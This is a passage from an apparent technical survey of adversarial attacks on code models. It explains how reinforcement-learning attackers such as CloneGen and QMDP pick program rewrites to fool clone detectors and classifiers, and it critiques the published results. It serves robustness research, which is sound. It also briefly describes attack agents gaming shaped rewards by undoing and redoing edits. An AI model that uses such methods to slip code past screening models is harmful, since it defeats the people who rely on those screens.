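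With CodeBERT as the victim, 1,538 of 1,742 eligible functions gave a usable result, and 98.61 per cent of the rewritten versions, all but about 21, kept the original verdict. The figures for the other two victims are similar. Counting only attacks that kept the verdict lowered the success rates by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, so broken programs explain very little of STRIKE's success on the functions that ran. This may not hold for the other 12 per cent or so, since code that is hard to compile or run may also be harder to rewrite safely.

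For these data, Duan and colleagues list 21,854 training, 2,732 validation and 2,732 test functions, and an accuracy of 63.76 per cent for CodeBERT. The ALERT paper lists the same three sizes and the same accuracy for a different dataset, functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU. The execution check appears to use these figures too, since 1,742 is 63.76 per cent of 2,732, but functions from FFmpeg and QEMU don't come with Juliet's test programs. The match may have an innocent explanation, but the execution results deserve some caution until someone provides one.

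Duan and colleagues don't claim formal equivalence for clone detection or summarisation, and they didn't run the programs for these tasks because the datasets consist mostly of isolated snippets. In summarisation, a small change in behaviour may leave the reference summary correct. In clone detection, such a change is more likely to make the label wrong, and STRIKE's evidence that behaviour stays the same comes only from the static checks, similarity scores and human ratings.

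### Would a programmer write it?

A change can preserve a program's behaviour and still look unnatural. Yang, Shi and colleagues distinguish a program's operational semantics, which determine how it runs, from its natural semantics, the meaning that names and layout convey to a reader. In their example, MHM renames a variable from `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` and ALERT renames it to `queue`. Both changes preserve behaviour, but only ALERT's could pass for ordinary code. A change can also look natural but alter behaviour, as the endless `while` loop above does.

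To test ALERT's names, Yang and colleagues asked four people with at least four years of programming experience to rate changes to 100 short C snippets. Each snippet appeared in three versions, one from ALERT, one from MHM, and one from a variant of MHM that chose from ALERT's candidate names. The raters didn't know which attack had produced each version. They rated their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

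ALERT averaged 3.95. The original MHM averaged far less, though the paper reports its score as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results. The variant of MHM scored only slightly below ALERT, which suggests that the improvement comes mainly from the list of candidate names rather than from how ALERT searches it. However, there were only four raters, and the snippets were all under about 200 tokens and came from programs on which all three attacks had succeeded. The statement also combines whether a name is natural with whether it keeps the original meaning. For example, `queue` is a natural name, but a queue is not the same thing as a buffer.

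Duan and colleagues ran a larger study, with twelve raters and 330 pairs of programs, that covered changes to structure as well as names. STRIKE's programs scored near the top of the scale for naturalness, and CODA's scored lower. Agreement between the raters was moderate (0.679, where 1 is perfect).

How much naturalness matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a developer wants to know how a model handles code that colleagues might write, a failure on a name like `qmp_async_cmd_handler` is weak evidence. But a model that screens code from strangers may well receive such names, and excluding them from the test would hide a real weakness.

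## Writing the search as a sequence of rewarded decisions

Once the attacker has a set of safe rewrites, it has to choose which to apply, where, and in what order. It can't try every combination on a program with 2⁴⁵ variants. Reinforcement learning treats the attack as a series of decisions and learns from their results.

### States, actions and episodes

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a 1999 paper with the same title). In an attack on a code model, these are as follows.

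- The state is the current program, together with the number of changes the attacker may still make.
- An action is a rewrite and a place to apply it, such as turning the second `for` loop into a `while` loop. For a renaming, the action also includes the new name.
- The transition applies the rewrite. The same action on the same program normally gives the same new program, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1.
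- The reward is a number that the attacker receives after each action, usually calculated from the victim's output on the new program.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts if it comes later.

An episode starts with an original program and ends when the victim model makes an error or the budget of changes runs out. The state should include the remaining budget because, in a Markov decision process, what happens next can depend only on the current state and action.

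Some attackers also include the victim's latest output in the state. *Deep Q learning for fooling neural networks*, a 2018 paper on attacking image classifiers, defines the state as the image plus the class probabilities the victim gives it. Its attack divides the image into M × N blocks and changes one block per action, so there are always MN possible actions. When the attacker rewrites a program instead, the possible actions change along the way. For example, converting a loop removes one option and creates another. Renaming also adds many actions, since five variables and 1,000 candidate names give 5,000 possible renamings.

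The policy, written π_θ(a | s), gives the probability of action a in state s. It is usually a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters. Training looks for the θ that gives the highest expected value of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. If the only reward is 1 for success and γ is 0.9, a success on the third change is worth 0.81 and one on the tenth only about 0.39. Discounting therefore favours short attacks even without a penalty for each change.

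### Learning without the victim's gradient

A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Zhang and colleagues write its probability as

p_θ(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The expected reward is the sum of p_θ(τ)R(τ) over all trajectories, where R(τ) is the total undiscounted reward of a trajectory. Changing θ changes how likely each trajectory is, but not its reward, because the same rewrites produce the same program and the victim model produces the same output for that program. The attacker therefore only has to differentiate p_θ(τ) to find the gradient of the expected reward.

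The derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum contain θ, so the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where J(θ) is the expected reward and E is the average over trajectories. The victim's output appears only inside R(τ), as a number that multiplies the gradient of the policy's log-probability. The victim could be a web service or even a person, since the attacker never differentiates its answer.

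This also gets around the problem that a variable's name can't change gradually from `array` to `mstyleids`, because the probability of choosing `mstyleids` can rise in small steps, such as from 0.01 to 0.02. The disadvantage is that the attacker's estimate of the average is noisy, since it comes from a limited number of episodes and each episode uses queries.

Subtracting a baseline b, typically the average reward so far, makes the estimate less noisy:

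∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Gₜ includes only rewards from step t onwards, because an action can't affect earlier rewards. An action becomes more likely if it led to more reward than the baseline and less likely if it led to less. The baseline doesn't bias the gradient estimate, because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's effects cancel out on average.

### One update by hand

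Suppose each episode ends after the attacker applies one of three rewrites to a program. The policy has a preference h_a for each rewrite a and converts these preferences to probabilities with the softmax formula, π(a) = e^{h_a} / Σ_b e^{h_b}. All three preferences start at 0, so each rewrite starts with probability 0.333.

The attacker happens to choose the second rewrite, the victim errs, and the reward is 1. With a baseline of 0.2, the result is 0.8 better than expected. For a softmax policy, the gradient of log π(2) is 1 − 0.333 = 0.667 for the second preference and −0.333 for each of the others. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new preferences are

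h₂ = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.267

h₁ = h₃ = 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.333) = −0.133

and the new probability of the second rewrite is

π(2) = e^0.267 / (e^0.267 + 2e^−0.133) = 1.306 / 3.056 = 0.427

The other two fall to about 0.286 each. If the second rewrite had failed and received a reward of 0, the same calculation with 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 would have lowered its probability to about 0.312.

### Using each query more than once

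The basic policy-gradient method discards its episodes after each update, because they come from an outdated policy, and the attacker must query the victim again. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes several update steps on each batch of episodes. Reusing episodes helps when queries are slow or expensive.

PPO compares the new probability of each action with the probability it had when the attacker collected the data:

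ρₜ = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

It then maximises the average of

min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ )

where Aₜ, the advantage, estimates how much better the action turned out than expected, and ε is often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

In the worked example, the ratio after one step is 0.427 / 0.333 = 1.28. This is above 1.2, so raising the probability further would not increase the clipped objective, and more steps on the same data would give that success no further weight. The clip doesn't prevent the first step from overshooting, because the ratio starts at 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops increasing the objective once the ratio falls below 0.8.

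Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The negative average is mainly due to one task, where training left the policy much worse than random. Robot control is very different from rewriting programs, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation, requiring little computation, to a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy.

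### Q-learning

Q-learning derives a policy from estimates of Q(s, a), the expected total of future rewards if the attacker takes action a in state s and then makes the best choices it can. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) gives the standard update after an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

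The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose converting a loop has an estimated value of 0.1 and earns no reward, but makes possible a next rewrite with an estimated value of 0.8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the conversion's estimated value rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.41 because of the rewrite it makes possible. As in the policy-gradient method, the victim's output affects the calculation only through the numerical reward r.

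*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that Q-learning can learn from actions that a different policy chose, so the attacker can reuse old queries. The basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of values, reaches the correct values only if it keeps trying every action in every state. Attackers therefore choose some actions at random, for instance on 10 per cent of steps.

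A table with a row for each of 2⁴⁵ programs is impractical. A neural network can estimate the values instead, but the guarantee for tables no longer applies. Schulman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Q-learning with such approximations fails on many simple problems, though they acknowledged that it works well in video games with a fixed list of actions. Code rewriting is closer to these games than to robot control. *Generating Adversarial Examples of Source Code Classification Models* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) bases its attack, QMDP, on Q-learning.

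### What to reward

The simplest reward is 1 when the victim errs and 0 otherwise. If the victim was right about every original program and there is no discounting, the average reward per episode equals the attack success rate. This reward works even when the victim returns only a label, but it gives no feedback before the first success.

When the victim returns confidence scores, the attacker can instead receive the drop in confidence at each step. Let cₜ be the probability that the victim gives its original, correct answer after t changes, and let the reward be rₜ = cₜ₋₁ − cₜ. If the confidence goes from 0.97 to 0.71, then 0.80, then 0.45, the rewards are 0.26, −0.09 and 0.35. They add up to 0.52, which is also 0.97 − 0.45. In general, everything between the first and last values cancels:

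(c₀ − c₁) + (c₁ − c₂) + … + (c_T−1 − c_T) = c₀ − c_T

So without discounting, the attacker gains nothing from a temporary drop in confidence, and it can accept a rewrite that raises confidence if a later one lowers it by more. With γ = 0.9, the terms no longer cancel, and the three discounted rewards add up to about 0.46.

STRIKE, by Duan and colleagues, uses the same kind of drop in confidence to guide its search but doesn't learn from it. At each step of its renaming stage, it applies the renaming that leaves the lowest confidence, even if confidence is higher than before. The search stops after two renamings in a row that don't help.

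A third kind of reward also penalizes the size of the change. The 2018 attack on images gives +10 for changing the label, −1 for failing and −0.1 for every modification. The table shows all three rewards, without discounting, for invented attacks on a two-class classifier whose initial confidence is 0.97.

| Episode | Success only | Total confidence drop | Bonus with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
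| Success after 2 changes, confidence 0.45 | 1 | 0.52 | 9.8 |
| Success after 10 changes, confidence 0.20 | 1 | 0.77 | 9.0 |
| Failure after 10 changes, confidence 0.52 | 0 | 0.45 | −2.0 |

The confidence drop is nearly the same for the first success and the failure, so using it alone as the reward can lead training towards the wrong policy. A policy that lowers every program's confidence from 0.97 to 0.52 gets an average reward of 0.45 but never succeeds. One that lowers half of the programs to 0.20 and the other half only to 0.90 averages 0.42, but succeeds half the time. Adding a bonus of 1 for each success raises the second policy's average to 0.92 and leaves the first at 0.45.

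Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when an extra reward can guide learning without changing which policy is best. Their answer is a reward of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called the potential, can be any function of the state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that this condition is necessary, in the sense that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless something more is known about the problem.

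A confidence drop has this form if γ = 1 and Φ(s) = −c. But the theorem assumes that all episodes end in the same final state and therefore at the same potential. If that potential is 0, an episode that stops at a confidence of 0.45 must receive another 0.45 at the end. The extra rewards then add up to the starting confidence, 0.97, whichever rewrites the attacker chose, so only the success bonus distinguishes good policies from bad ones.

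If the attacker leaves out that final shaping term, it is also rewarded for low confidence itself. That may be a sensible aim, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy is the one with the most successes. If the attacker includes the term, shaping gives it a head start in learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts from suitably chosen Q-values.

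Penalties for edits are meant to change which policy is best. The experimenter can base the penalty on the number of rewrites, the number of characters changed, or a language model's estimate of how unusual the new code looks. If the penalty is too large, an attacker that is allowed to stop will learn to do nothing. For example, if success adds 1, each change subtracts 0.1, and three changes give a 20 per cent chance of success, the average reward for an attempt is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

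### How training goes wrong

If the attacker is rewarded only for success, it may never start learning. Suppose random rewrites succeed in one episode out of 1,000. A batch of 100 episodes then has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no success, in which case all its rewards are 0 and, with a baseline of 0, so is the update. The average reward stays flat and the action probabilities hardly change. It can help to use a larger budget, start with programs where the victim is less confident, or reward drops in the victim's confidence.

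Another problem is that some rewrites can be repeated indefinitely. A program has a limited number of `for` loops to rewrite, but Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can insert any amount of junk code. If insertion often lowers the victim's confidence a little, the policy may keep inserting until the budget runs out. Programs then grow longer as training continues, and most of the logged actions are insertions. CloneGen's reward discourages this by giving a larger penalty for each further insertion in an episode, though a fixed cap on added lines would be simpler.

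The attacker may also undo changes and make them again if the experimenter rewards drops in confidence but ignores rises. Suppose turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop lowers confidence from 0.97 to 0.71 and earns 0.26, and changing it back loses no reward. After ten rounds the attacker has earned 2.6 and the program is unchanged. Klassen quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained software to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In a code attack, the sign of this problem is a log that alternates between a rewrite and its reverse while reward rises and the success rate doesn't. If the experimenter counts rises in confidence as negative rewards, each round trip earns zero.

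Training can also lead the policy to choose one rewrite almost every time. In the worked example, a second success with the same rewrite and baseline would raise that rewrite's probability from 0.427 to about 0.513. A few lucky early successes can therefore leave the other rewrites almost untried. The experimenter can watch for this by tracking the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. Schulman and colleagues suggest adding an entropy bonus to PPO's objective to keep the policy exploring, though they didn't use one in their robot experiments.

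Collapse isn't always a mistake, since one rewrite may be the best. But a tester who wants to find all of a model's weaknesses will find only the one this rewrite exploits. Training again with that rewrite disabled shows whether others work too.

The most serious failure for a robustness test is a policy that earns rewards by changing what programs do. Removing broken programs only at the end makes the success rate more accurate, but by then the policy has learned to break programs and will waste many of its attempts doing so. A rising share of rejected programs during training is a warning sign. It is better to check each program first and give no reward if the check fails. If the check consists of running tests, the policy may still learn to change behavior in ways the tests miss. Keeping some test inputs out of training and using them only for the final count would reveal some of these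 changes.

### One policy for many programs, or one for each

An attacker can train a single policy on many programs and then use it on new ones. The policy needs the program as input, because the best rewrite for a sorting function may be useless on a parser. It may need only a few queries during an attack, because it can use what it learned in training. The experimenter has to test it on programs outside the training set, since a high success rate on the training programs could come from memorising what worked on each one.

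Alternatively, the attacker can train a new policy for each program. This policy can be as simple as the one in the worked example, with one preference for each possible change, because it never has to handle another program. But all the queries used to train it count toward the number needed to attack that program. By this report's definition, this is an untrained search, even though it uses reinforcement learning, because nothing learned from one program carries over to the next.

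The two kinds can use the same reward and update formula, so you can't tell from the algorithm's name which one an experiment used. If a single policy needs 100,000 training queries and then saves 50 queries per program, it has to attack 2,000 programs to save as many queries as its training used.

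## Training an attacker to choose structural rewrites

Attackers who change a program's structure often choose the changes at random or from experience, which Pan and colleagues say makes the attacks inefficient. Better choices could matter a lot, because Yang and colleagues report that code models are more sensitive to structural changes than to dead code or new names. In 2021, two groups tried using reinforcement learning to choose the changes. Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train CloneGen's attacker against clone detectors, and Tian and colleagues used Q-learning for QMDP, which attacks models that classify programs.

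### How CloneGen's attacker chooses

At each step, CloneGen's policy picks one of the 15 rewrites. A bidirectional LSTM first turns the program into a list of numbers, which the policy uses to calculate a probability for each rewrite. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information over a long sequence, and a bidirectional one reads the sequence both forwards and backwards.

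The software samples a rewrite from these probabilities, applies it, and passes the original and rewritten programs to TextLSTM, a surrogate clone detector that is also a bidirectional LSTM. If TextLSTM classifies the pair as "not a clone", the attacker gets the large reward for evasion. PPO then adjusts the policy.

The policy chooses among 15 kinds of rewrite at each step, so there are 15³ = 3,375 possible sequences of three rewrites, compared with 2⁴⁵ ways to fill in the bits for the banknote program. The policy's encoder and the surrogate both process the program as a sequence, so the policy can probably detect many of the features that affect the surrogate's output. It may have more difficulty detecting the features that affect a tree-based detector.

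### The reward

If the surrogate no longer recognises the two programs as clones, the attacker receives +10. Otherwise it receives

r = −0.5 × sim(Pₜ₋₁, Pₜ)

where sim measures how similar the program's text is before and after the step. Inserting junk code costs extra, and the extra cost grows with each insertion.

Each step that fails to evade the surrogate therefore loses the attacker up to half a point. The attacker can't gain points by making and undoing the same change, since both steps lose points. The penalty is small compared with the 10-point bonus, so one more step is worth taking if it has more than about a 5 per cent chance of success (0.05 × 10 = 0.5). An attack that succeeds only on its eleventh step still scores at least 5 points if it uses no junk code.

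The similarity term gives the attacker very little guidance. If similarity is the share of text left unchanged, a rewrite that changes 2 per cent of a program gets a penalty of 0.49, and one that changes 6 per cent gets 0.47. The penalties measure how much text changed, but not whether the surrogate came any closer to an error. On long programs, the reward stays close to −0.5 until the first success, so training still depends on finding some successes by chance.

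The term is also why junk code needs its own penalty. Inserting code changes a lot of text, which lowers the similarity and therefore the ordinary penalty.

Zhang and colleagues' text and formula give different values for similarity when a step leaves the program unchanged. This case could come up often. In the banknote program, 6 of the 15 operators cannot be applied anywhere, so an untrained policy that gives all 15 the same probability would pick one of those 6 40 per cent of the time, unless the software excludes unavailable rewrites from its choices.

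The example below sets the similarity of identical programs to 1, which fits the purpose of the penalty. An idle step then receives the full penalty of 0.5, and the policy learns to avoid it. If the similarity were 0, an idle step would receive no penalty and would score higher than any rewrite that failed to fool the surrogate. Early in training, when almost every rewrite fails, the policy might then learn to stay idle.

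### A three-step episode

The similarity values in this example are invented.

| Step | Rewrite | Similarity to the previous version | Surrogate's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | 0.96 | Clone | −0.48 |
| 2 | Rename the variables | 0.90 | Clone | −0.45 |
| 3 | Split a declaration | Not needed | Not a clone | +10 |

The episode's total reward is 9.07. If the third rewrite had failed with a similarity of 0.94, its reward would have been −0.47 and the total −1.40.

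The attacker updates its policy using the total reward from each step onwards. Without discounting, that is 9.07 for the loop, 9.55 for the renaming and 10 for the declaration. All three are far above the baseline of 2, so all three choices become more likely in similar programs. But the loop and the declaration might have been enough without the renaming, and one episode can't show whether they were. The difference emerges only over many episodes with and without the renaming, and each step of each episode requires a call to the surrogate.

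### Results on three detectors

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned attacker with three other strategies on the 52,000 programs of OJClone. Random search picks rewrites at random. A genetic algorithm keeps a set of candidates, then combines and mutates the better ones. MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo) makes a series of random changes and accepts or rejects each one according to a probability rule.

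They tested the results on three detectors. TextLSTM reads program text, while ASTNN and TBCCD work from the syntax tree. TBCCD applies a convolution to the tree, combining each node with its neighbours. The table gives each detector's F1 score, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last row gives the time each strategy took to generate its programs.

| | Random | Genetic | MCMC | Learned |
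|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextLSTM | 0.882 | 0.666 | 0.877 | 0.502 |
| ASTNN | 0.701 | 0.592 | 0.676 | 0.530 |
| TBCCD | 0.891 | 0.739 | 0.908 | 0.863 |
| Hours | 0.88 | 4.33 | 20.70 | 168 |

The learned attacker did best against TextLSTM and ASTNN. It lowered TextLSTM's F1 to about what a coin toss would score on a test with equal numbers of clones and non-clones. Against TBCCD, it did only slightly better than random search and much worse than the genetic algorithm.

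The learned attacker received a detector's outputs during training, while the genetic and MCMC searches got no feedback from any detector. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of feedback. A genetic search that could query TextLSTM might have matched or beaten the learned attacker on that detector.

Even without any feedback, the genetic algorithm lowered all three scores well below those from random search, while MCMC took almost five times as long and hardly improved on random search. The genetic algorithm may simply have rewritten the programs more heavily. That would make it a useful baseline, but heavy rewriting also gives CloneGen's unsafe rules more chances to break a program.

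### How many clones evade detection

Zhang and colleagues report that 40.1 per cent of the rewritten clones evade ASTNN and 32.9 per cent evade TBCCD. They calculate evasion as 1 minus recall, where recall is the share of true clone pairs that the detector recognises. Both figures need some correction.

The 32.9 per cent for TBCCD matches the row for the genetic algorithm. The learned attacker's figure is 12.9 per cent, lower than the 14.5 per cent for random search. By this measure, after a week of computation, the learned attacker produced programs that TBCCD recognised slightly more often than randomly rewritten ones.

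The learned attacker still lowers TBCCD's F1 more than random search does because F1 also depends on precision. Precision is the share of reported clones that are real, so false alarms reduce it. The next table converts the scores into errors per 1,000 true clone pairs, with false alarms calculated from the published F1 and recall.

| Strategy against TBCCD | Clones missed | Approximate false alarms |
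|---|---|---|
| Random | 145 | 64 |
| Genetic | 329 | 145 |
| Learned | 129 | 148 |

The learned attacker more than doubled the false alarms, although it was rewarded only for making the surrogate miss clones. This is possibly because the policy applies the same few rewrites to most programs, which could make unrelated programs look more alike. False alarms don't help a clone evade detection, so the drop in F1 from 0.891 to 0.863 is not evidence of evasion.

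The ASTNN figures have a different problem. For the learned attacker, Zhang and colleagues list a precision of 0.739, a recall of 0.599 and an F1 of 0.530. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, which gives

2 × 0.739 × 0.599 / (0.739 + 0.599) ≈ 0.66

The figure of 0.530 cannot be the harmonic mean of the two numbers it combines, because it is lower than both. The figures are consistent if each measure is the average of its separate values for clones and non-clones.

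This explanation can be checked if we assume that the test contained equal numbers of clone and non-clone pairs. The only unknowns are then the share of clones and the share of non-clones that ASTNN recognised. The published recall and precision determine both, so F1 can be used to test the explanation.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Non-clones | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
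| Average | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The average F1 agrees with the published 0.530, so averaging over both classes is a likely explanation. If so, ASTNN missed about 78 per cent of the rewritten clones. The headline figure of 40.1 per cent would then greatly understate the attack's success against ASTNN, because it would be the error rate over all pairs, including the unrelated pairs, on which ASTNN made few mistakes.

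However, we can't tell from the averages which class is which, because swapping the first two rows gives the same averages. If the rows were swapped, only about 2 per cent of clones would have evaded ASTNN. This is less likely, since the attacker was trained specifically to produce missed clones, but only ASTNN's individual predictions could rule it out.

TextLSTM's published F1 scores aren't the harmonic means of its precision and recall either; only TBCCD's are. Readers can therefore safely compare strategies on the same detector, but can't use the F1 scores of 0.530 for ASTNN and 0.863 for TBCCD to judge how much weaker ASTNN is.

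### Does the attack transfer from its surrogate?

TextLSTM supplied the rewards during training, so the result on TextLSTM shows that the policy learned to mislead the model it was trained against. Only the results on ASTNN and TBCCD show whether the rewrites also work on other detectors.

The learned attacker lowered ASTNN's score to 0.530, from 0.701 under random rewriting, which suggests that part of what it learned carried over. But fewer clones evaded TBCCD than under random rewriting, so nothing useful seems to have carried over to that detector.

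The detectors' designs may explain the difference. ASTNN uses a recurrent network, as the surrogate TextLSTM does, although it applies the network to pieces of a syntax tree. TBCCD has less in common with the surrogate. Yang and colleagues describe a similar limitation in SCAD, an attack on models that identify a program's author, which works only if the surrogate and the victim extract similar features from code. But two detectors are too few to show whether architecture or something else caused the difference.

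ASTNN may also be an easy target. *Investigating the Generalizability of Deep Learning based Clone Detectors* (2023) tested ASTNN, CodeBERT and a third detector, CCLearner, on different combinations of training and test data. None generalised well to new data, and the results for ASTNN and CCLearner also depended strongly on the type of clone. The study changed datasets instead of rewriting programs, but its results are consistent with ASTNN's modest score under random rewriting.

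The training data matter too. Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of transfer: the surrogate and the victim may be trained on the same dataset, on different samples of the same kind of data, or on different kinds of data. CloneGen's experiments are based on OJClone, which puts them at or near the first and presumably easiest case. Someone testing a commercial detector can rarely train a surrogate on that detector's own data. However, SCAD worked best when the two training sets overlapped by 90 per cent, so identical data isn't always the easiest case.

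CloneGen's reward may limit transfer. The surrogate, TextLSTM, returns only a label, so a program just past its decision boundary earns the same 10 points as one far past it. Another detector may still classify the program just past the boundary as a clone.

Another attack in Yang and colleagues' survey addresses this. Quiring and colleagues, who also attack models that identify authors, keep searching for a fixed number of rounds even after they first fool their surrogate. They collect several successful programs and send the victim those on which the surrogate's loss is highest. CloneGen could do something similar if its surrogate returned confidence scores. Training on several surrogates with different architectures might also help, for instance by giving the 10 points only to programs that fool all of them.

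### A week of computation

The learned attacker took 168 hours for 52,000 programs, an average of 11.6 seconds per program, compared with 1.4 seconds for MCMC, 0.3 for the genetic algorithm and 0.06 for random search. It took about 39 times as long as the genetic algorithm and 191 times as long as random search.

How much this matters depends on how much of the week went to training rather than generation. If most of it went to training, the same policy could rewrite another 52,000 programs fairly quickly. If the policy needs 11.6 seconds for every new program, a tester could instead use that time to run the genetic algorithm dozens of times on each program and keep the best result.

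The project's public instructions list separate commands for training and testing that use the same saved policy file, which suggests that one policy is used for many programs. But the example training command names a single C file, so it is unclear how many programs the policy learns from.

Zhang and colleagues made available a small test version of their software and the programs that all four strategies generated, and promised to publish the remaining code once their paper was accepted. The journal version appeared in May 2023, but the undated instructions list the learned attacker, the heuristic searches and TextLSTM as not yet open source. Other researchers can compile the generated programs, check whether they still behave like the originals, and test newer detectors on them. To retrain the attacker with a different reward or surrogate, they would have to rebuild it.

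These results come from the 2021 preprint. The journal version by Zhang and colleagues may differ, because its abstract mentions three state-of-the-art machine-learning detectors and the preprint's mentions two. The third may be TextLSTM or a detector not tested in the preprint. The journal abstract also describes the learned strategy as the most effective at lowering the detectors' accuracy, but in the preprint this is true only for TextLSTM and ASTNN, not for TBCCD.

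According to *Auto-SPT* (2025), detecting Type-4 clones accurately and at scale is still an open problem. These clones do the same thing but are written differently. The paper cites GPTCloneBench, a benchmark on which detectors miss many clones in realistic code. CloneGen's pairs should be easier to detect in one respect, because the second program is a rewritten copy of the first and usually keeps much of its structure.

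### The Q-learning attack from the same year

QMDP has the same basic aim as CloneGen, but it attacks program classifiers instead of clone detectors. A clone detector compares the rewritten program with the original, so the attacker has to make the two look different. The classifiers QMDP attacks sort programs by the problem they solve. Each takes one program at a time, so the attacker has to make the rewritten program look as if it belongs to another class, no matter which.

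Pan and colleagues' survey lists five kinds of change that QMDP can make:

- exchanging the two branches of an `if` statement
- replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, or the reverse
- splitting or merging declarations, such as `int a, b;` and `int a; int b;`
- separating a variable's initial value from its declaration, or joining the two
- replacing one input function with another, such as C's `scanf` with C++'s `cin`

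None of these rewrites renames anything, although the survey also mentions QMDP when discussing renaming attacks. The list is much shorter than CloneGen's and doesn't include inserting dead code, so QMDP can't lower a victim model's accuracy by padding programs with more and more junk.

Most of these changes are easy to make safely. Swapping the branches of an `if` preserves behaviour as long as the condition is also negated. Replacing `scanf` with `cin` needs more care. `scanf("%c", &c)` reads the next character even if it is a space, while `cin >> c` normally skips spaces, so a program that counts the spaces in a line would give a different answer. The new version also needs a C++ compiler, which matters if the original was plain C.

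According to the survey, QMDP uses reinforcement learning to find an "attack value" for each change, and these values guide the attack. This fits Q-learning, but the description doesn't make clear whether QMDP reuses the values from one program on the next. If it learns them again for every program, it is an untrained search in the sense used earlier.

Tian and colleagues used QMDP to attack an LSTM and ASTNN with black-box access, without aiming for a particular wrong class. MHM, the renaming attack from 2020, had also attacked a recurrent classifier and ASTNN. Comparing the two attacks would help show whether learned structural changes work better than sampled names on these models, but Pan and colleagues don't give QMDP's success rates or its reward formula.

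## Training an attacker to replace tokens

CloneGen and QMDP learn which kinds of rewrite to apply. An attacker can also replace individual tokens, but then it has far more options. A function of 46 tokens with 50 candidates per token has 2,300 possible single replacements and about 2.6 million possible pairs. CodeAttack, from 2023, chooses among them with a greedy search. CARL, published by Yao and colleagues in 2024, trains a policy to choose replacements for the same three tasks: summarisation, translation and repair.

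### How CodeAttack chooses replacements

To rank the tokens by their influence on the victim's output, CodeAttack hides one token xᵢ at a time and computes

I(xᵢ) = Σ oₜ − Σ o′ₜ

where oₜ is the victim's score for the t-th token of its output on the original program, and o′ₜ is the corresponding score when xᵢ is hidden. The larger the drop, the higher the token ranks. The two outputs can differ in length, so a token may also rank highly just because the victim wrote less without it.

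The attacker then hides a high-ranking token and uses a copy of CodeBERT to predict replacements. CodeBERT was pretrained partly on this task, and the step needs no queries to the victim. Jha and Reddy keep the 50 most likely predictions and filter them by token class. An identifier can replace only an identifier, a keyword only a keyword, and a literal value such as a number only another literal value. The substitute may also have one more or one fewer operator or bracket than the original, a change they compare to a typing error.

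Finally, the attacker tries the remaining substitutes on the victim model until the output degrades enough. If none is sufficient, it keeps one change and moves on to the next token. It may change at most 40 per cent of the tokens, and the cosine similarity between the old and new programs must stay above 0.5.

### CodeAttack's results

The table shows CodeAttack's results for translating C# to Java, repairing Java functions and summarising PHP functions. The quality scores are CodeBLEU for the first two tasks and BLEU for the third.

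| Task | Victim | Quality before | Quality after | Success (%) | Queries | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | CodeT5 | 73.99 | 61.72 | 89.3 | 36.8 | 2.6 |
| Translation | CodeBERT | 71.16 | 54.14 | 97.7 | 26.4 | 1.7 |
| Translation | GraphCodeBERT | 66.80 | 38.81 | 98.0 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| Repair | CodeT5 | 61.13 | 53.21 | 99.4 | 30.7 | 2.1 |
| Repair | CodeBERT | 61.33 | 52.02 | 99.4 | 26.0 | 1.6 |
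| Repair | GraphCodeBERT | 62.16 | 51.97 | 99.5 | 24.7 | 1.7 |
| Summarisation | CodeT5 | 20.06 | 11.06 | 82.8 | 314.9 | 10.1 |
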